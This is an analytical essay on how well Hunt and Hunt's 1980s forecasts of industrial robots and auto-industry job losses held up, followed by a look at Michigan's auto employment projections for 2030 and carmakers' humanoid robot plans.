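Hunt and Hunt predicted that the auto industry would lose 30,000 to 50,000 jobs to robots, at least a quarter of the jobs that robots would eliminate nationally. Michigan had 35.5 percent of the industry's production workers, so they assigned it the same share of the robots. They predicted that the state would lose 13,500 to 23,900 jobs, about three-quarters of them in the auto industry and most of those in the southeast. The Michigan percentages are based on employment in 1978, a peak year, so they are smaller than they would be on the 1980 base.

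Hunt and Hunt didn't expect many layoffs. They cite a thesis by Jeffrey Krause of the General Motors Institute, who calculated that GM's planned robots would displace 28,000 workers by 1990, while 97,000 would leave the company anyway. Hunt and Hunt feared instead that young people would find "more and more factory gates closed". The later German and Midwestern studies support that view.

They also expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs nationally, including 5,000 to 18,000 in Michigan, making, installing and maintaining the robots. More than half of these jobs would require at least two years of college. Most of the jobs lost would be semi-skilled or unskilled, so few displaced painters could expect to become robot technicians without retraining.

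### Millions of jobs lost, or millions created

Other forecasts of the time predicted far larger losses. The economist Pat Choate warned that robots and foreign production would probably displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers, many of them before 1990. American factories employed only 20.5 million people in 1978. Choate didn't separate the jobs robots would take from those that would go abroad, so nobody could have tested his forecast for robots alone.

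Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. As Hunt and Hunt point out, even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots, which would have meant ten technicians per robot.

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University asked 16 companies how much of the work in various occupations a robot could do. They concluded that robots could theoretically replace 4 million factory operatives, though this would take at least 20 years, and might replace almost all such workers by 2025. The survey measured what was technically possible, but a robot may be able to do a job long before a company finds one worth buying. In late 2026, American car and parts plants still employ almost a million people.

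During the 1961 recession, Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit "will probably never go back to making automobiles", partly because of automation. Auto employment reached new records a few years later. Hunt and Hunt used this example to argue that people often blame machines for job losses caused by a slump in sales.

### The results for 1990

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) reports the trade association's count of 37,000 robots. The US had 53,000 around the end of 1994, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), so it reached Hunt and Hunt's lower figure about four years late. The boldest industry forecasts were for 150,000 robots in 1990, but the US did not have that many until about 2005, when the total was 158,000 according to Assembly Magazine's *Robotics industry had a record 2005*.

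| | Forecast for 1990 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the US | 50,000-100,000 | about 37,000 |
| Robots in the auto industry | 15,000-25,000 | perhaps 15,000-18,500 |
| Jobs eliminated by robots | 100,000-200,000 | about 74,000, at two per robot |
| Jobs at US robot makers | 8,700-17,400 | 1,345 in 1989, at surviving companies |

The 74,000 is an estimate, because nobody counted the jobs that robots eliminated. It comes from using Hunt and Hunt's formula with the correct number of robots. Their rate of two jobs lost per robot is fairly close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1990 to 2007, which imply a loss of just over two factory jobs per robot.

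The auto figure is also an estimate. GM accounted for 40 percent of the robot market in the mid-1980s, according to Tech Monitor, so the whole auto industry probably had 40 to 50 percent of the country's robots. If so, Hunt and Hunt's forecast for cars was roughly right, and most of their error came from other industries, which would have had at most 22,000 robots instead of the forecast of at least 35,000. If each robot eliminated two jobs, carmakers and their suppliers would have cut 30,000 to 37,000 jobs, or 6 to 8 percent of the operatives and labourers they employed in 1980.

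The forecasts for individual occupations are harder to check. In the 1989 MIT survey, American-owned plants had automated 34 percent of painting steps, which looks close to the forecast for painters. But the survey counted all kinds of machinery and covered only assembly plants, while the forecast counted only robots and included small suppliers.

Forecasts for assembly robots were more clearly wrong. GM planned to have 5,000 assembly robots by 1990, more than for any other task, and Hunt and Hunt expected 4,200 to 8,800 across the auto industry. The MIT survey found that American-owned plants had automated only about 1 percent of assembly steps, though some robots may have been assembling smaller components in parts plants.

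Total auto employment rose by about 6 percent between 1980 and 1989. Hunt and Hunt correctly predicted that the industry would recover strongly from the slump but might not regain its 1978 peak. As an exercise, they also subtracted their estimate of robot job losses from the government's employment projections, which left growth of 15 to 29 percent for the 1980s, but they warned against treating this as a serious forecast. Even the low end was about 9 percentage points too high, a larger error than the 4 to 6 percent of all auto jobs that they expected robots to eliminate. A forecaster who predicted the effect of robots exactly could therefore still have been badly wrong about total employment by misjudging car sales.

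The forecast of new jobs at robot makers failed because American factories bought their robots abroad. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* reports that imports supplied at least 62.7 percent of the American market in 1989. Experts in a survey that Hunt and Hunt used had expected imports to stay at about 20 percent. Maintenance work can't move abroad as robot manufacturing can. At Hunt and Hunt's rate of one technician for every ten robots on each shift, 37,000 robots running two shifts would have needed about 7,400 technicians.

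### Why robots spread more slowly

Hunt and Hunt could have made a better forecast from the growth rates they cited. The number of computers in the US had grown by about 25 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and the number of computer-controlled machine tools by about 15 percent. They used these figures to argue that new factory technology spreads gradually, but then forecast that the number of robots would grow by 30 to 40 percent a year. The actual rate was between 21 and 23 percent. If they had applied the growth rate of computers to robots, they would have predicted about 42,000 robots.

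The forecast relied on customers' plans, so it was vulnerable to a change of mind at GM. GM had scheduled almost two-thirds of its 14,000 planned robots for after 1985, when its first highly automated plants were already in trouble. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* describes cuts to Saturn, GM's new small-car project in Tennessee, whose president had decided against starting everything with a "big-bang approach". National robot sales fell from 6,748 in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986. GM's joint venture with Fanuc lost $90 million in orders from carmakers that complained of slow sales and a shortage of cash. Even the low forecast required companies to buy about 14,000 robots in 1990 alone. In 1994, a record year at the time, they were ordering at a rate of only about 8,300 a year.

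Cost probably explains much of the slower growth outside the auto industry. Hunt and Hunt cite an estimate of $125,000 for installing one robot to load a machine, including $55,000 for the robot itself. If it replaced two auto workers who each cost $45,000 a year in pay and benefits, it would pay for itself in about 17 months, ignoring maintenance. At a company whose workers cost $20,000 each, it would take just over three years, and most companies wanted their money back within two or three.

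BXA adds that early American robots were often too complicated and that buyers had unrealistic hopes for productivity. Many factories also had old machinery that worked poorly with robots. Hunt and Hunt had anticipated several of these obstacles, including high costs, a shortage of engineers and the reluctance of small firms, but underestimated how much they would slow the growth in robot use.

### Michigan's forecasts for 2030

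More than 40 years later, the Upjohn Institute is again forecasting Michigan's auto jobs for the state government. Its *Michigan's Automotive Workforce Transition*, by Erik Vasilauskas and Michael Horrigan, examines the shift from petrol cars to hybrids and electric cars, not the spread of robots. The projections, which the University of Michigan's 2026 report draws on, show the state's core auto employment rising slightly, from 173,000 jobs in 2024 to 175,000 in 2030. Employment in vehicle manufacturing would grow by 27.2 percent, while parts makers would lose 11,200 jobs, or 9.6 percent. Foundries, toolmakers and other firms further up the supply chain would lose another 4,100.

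The report's employment findings don't give a number of robots or a rate at which robots replace workers, but comparing them with production forecasts gives a rough idea of the change in labour per vehicle. The report cites forecasts that Michigan's vehicle production will rise by 27.5 percent over the decade, almost exactly as much as employment in vehicle manufacturing. If the two figures cover the same years, the projections imply that labour per vehicle will hardly change, despite any new robots.

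The table shows how many jobs Michigan's assembly plants would add between 2024 and 2030 if production grew by 27.5 percent but output per worker also rose. It starts from the 48,300 assembly jobs the state had in 2024.

| Yearly growth in output per worker | Assembly jobs added by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, the national rate for 2019-25 | about 12,000 |
| 2% | about 6,000 |
| 4%, the national rate in the 1990s | fewer than 1,000 |

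The projection of 13,000 new jobs is therefore reasonable if recent productivity trends continue, but a return to the productivity growth of the 1990s would eliminate nearly all of the gain. The state would then build many more vehicles with about the same number of workers, and a count of job losses would not show the effect of automation.

A forecast of Michigan's production includes both demand for vehicles and the state's share of the work, but it doesn't show how much depends on each. That matters because Michigan's share of assembly jobs has been falling for decades. The researchers finished their work before conflict broke out in Iran, so they did not account for its effects on energy prices. Although the report attributes stable employment to strong investment, it acknowledges that companies have cancelled, delayed or reduced several announced projects. The job projections rely on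 forecasts for whole industries instead of adding up these announcements, so they depend less on company plans than Hunt and Hunt's did.

The report attributes job losses at parts makers mainly to falling demand for transmissions, exhausts and other parts of petrol cars. It forecasts that hybrid and electric vehicles will grow from about 12 percent of Michigan's output in 2024 to about 50 percent in 2030, with hybrids growing faster at first. Hybrids still have engines, so the effect on suppliers depends heavily on how many of these vehicles are fully electric.

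Two years into the forecast period, parts employment has fallen faster than projected. Michigan's parts makers had lost about 7,000 jobs by October 2026, more than 60 percent of the loss projected for all six years. Assembly plants had about 1,000 fewer jobs than in 2024 and would need to add roughly 14,000 over the next four years to reach the 2030 projection. That is still possible if new models arrive on schedule.

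University of Michigan economists warned in November 2025 that the state would miss out on national job growth in 2026 because its workforce is ageing and its population is growing slowly, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Auto Industry Faces 'a Critical Time,' Report Says* (2026). If plants can't replace retiring workers, robots may fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

### Hunt and Hunt's method today

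The same method gives a rough forecast of Michigan's job losses to robots. The US auto industry installed roughly 13,500 robots in 2025, but probably only about 2,000 were additions, and the rest replaced old ones. If Michigan's share of the added robots matched its 16 percent share of the industry's jobs, the state gained about 330 robots. At two jobs lost per robot, they would eliminate about 660 jobs a year, or 0.4 percent of the state's auto employment.

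The result depends heavily on how many robots companies buy. If carmakers and suppliers doubled their purchases to 27,000 a year, the number of additional robots would rise almost eightfold, to about 15,500. Michigan would then lose about 5,000 jobs a year, or 3 percent, which normal attrition could still cover. The calculation assumes that a new robot does no more than the one it replaces, and it leaves out any jobs gained through lower costs and higher sales.

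### Humanoid robots and plans with dates

Carmakers are now testing humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs and can use workstations built for people. Artificial intelligence helps them handle objects that are not always in the same place. If they work well, they could take over final assembly jobs that the robots of the 1980s could not do. Toyota has signed a commercial deal to use Digit humanoids at a plant in Ontario, and BMW is extending its trials from South Carolina to Leipzig, according to the Miami Herald. Shawn Fain, the UAW's president, described humanoid robots as part of a "profound threat" to workers' way of life, Assembly Magazine reports.

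Hyundai has announced one of the most specific timetables. In January 2026 it said that its Atlas humanoids would begin sorting parts at its Georgia plant in 2028 and assembling components by 2030. It also plans a factory with the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year, but it would still have to find enough work that the robots can do reliably and at a reasonable cost.

Tesla has already missed one such target. In January 2025 Elon Musk said he was confident that several thousand of the company's Optimus humanoid robots would be doing useful work by the end of the year. A year later, he said Tesla was not yet using them in its factories in any material way.

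The effect of humanoid robots on jobs will depend on their speed and reliability as well as on the number sold. A humanoid that works as fast as a person for two shifts can replace two workers, as Hunt and Hunt assumed for earlier robots. At half that speed, it replaces one. A humanoid that mostly moves boxes that simpler machines already carry may replace nobody. But artificial intelligence is improving much faster than factory equipment did in the 1980s. A humanoid that can learn new tasks through software would avoid some of the engineering costs that held back earlier robots. The slow spread of those robots is therefore a good reason to doubt company timetables, but it is weak evidence about how many jobs humanoids will eventually replace.
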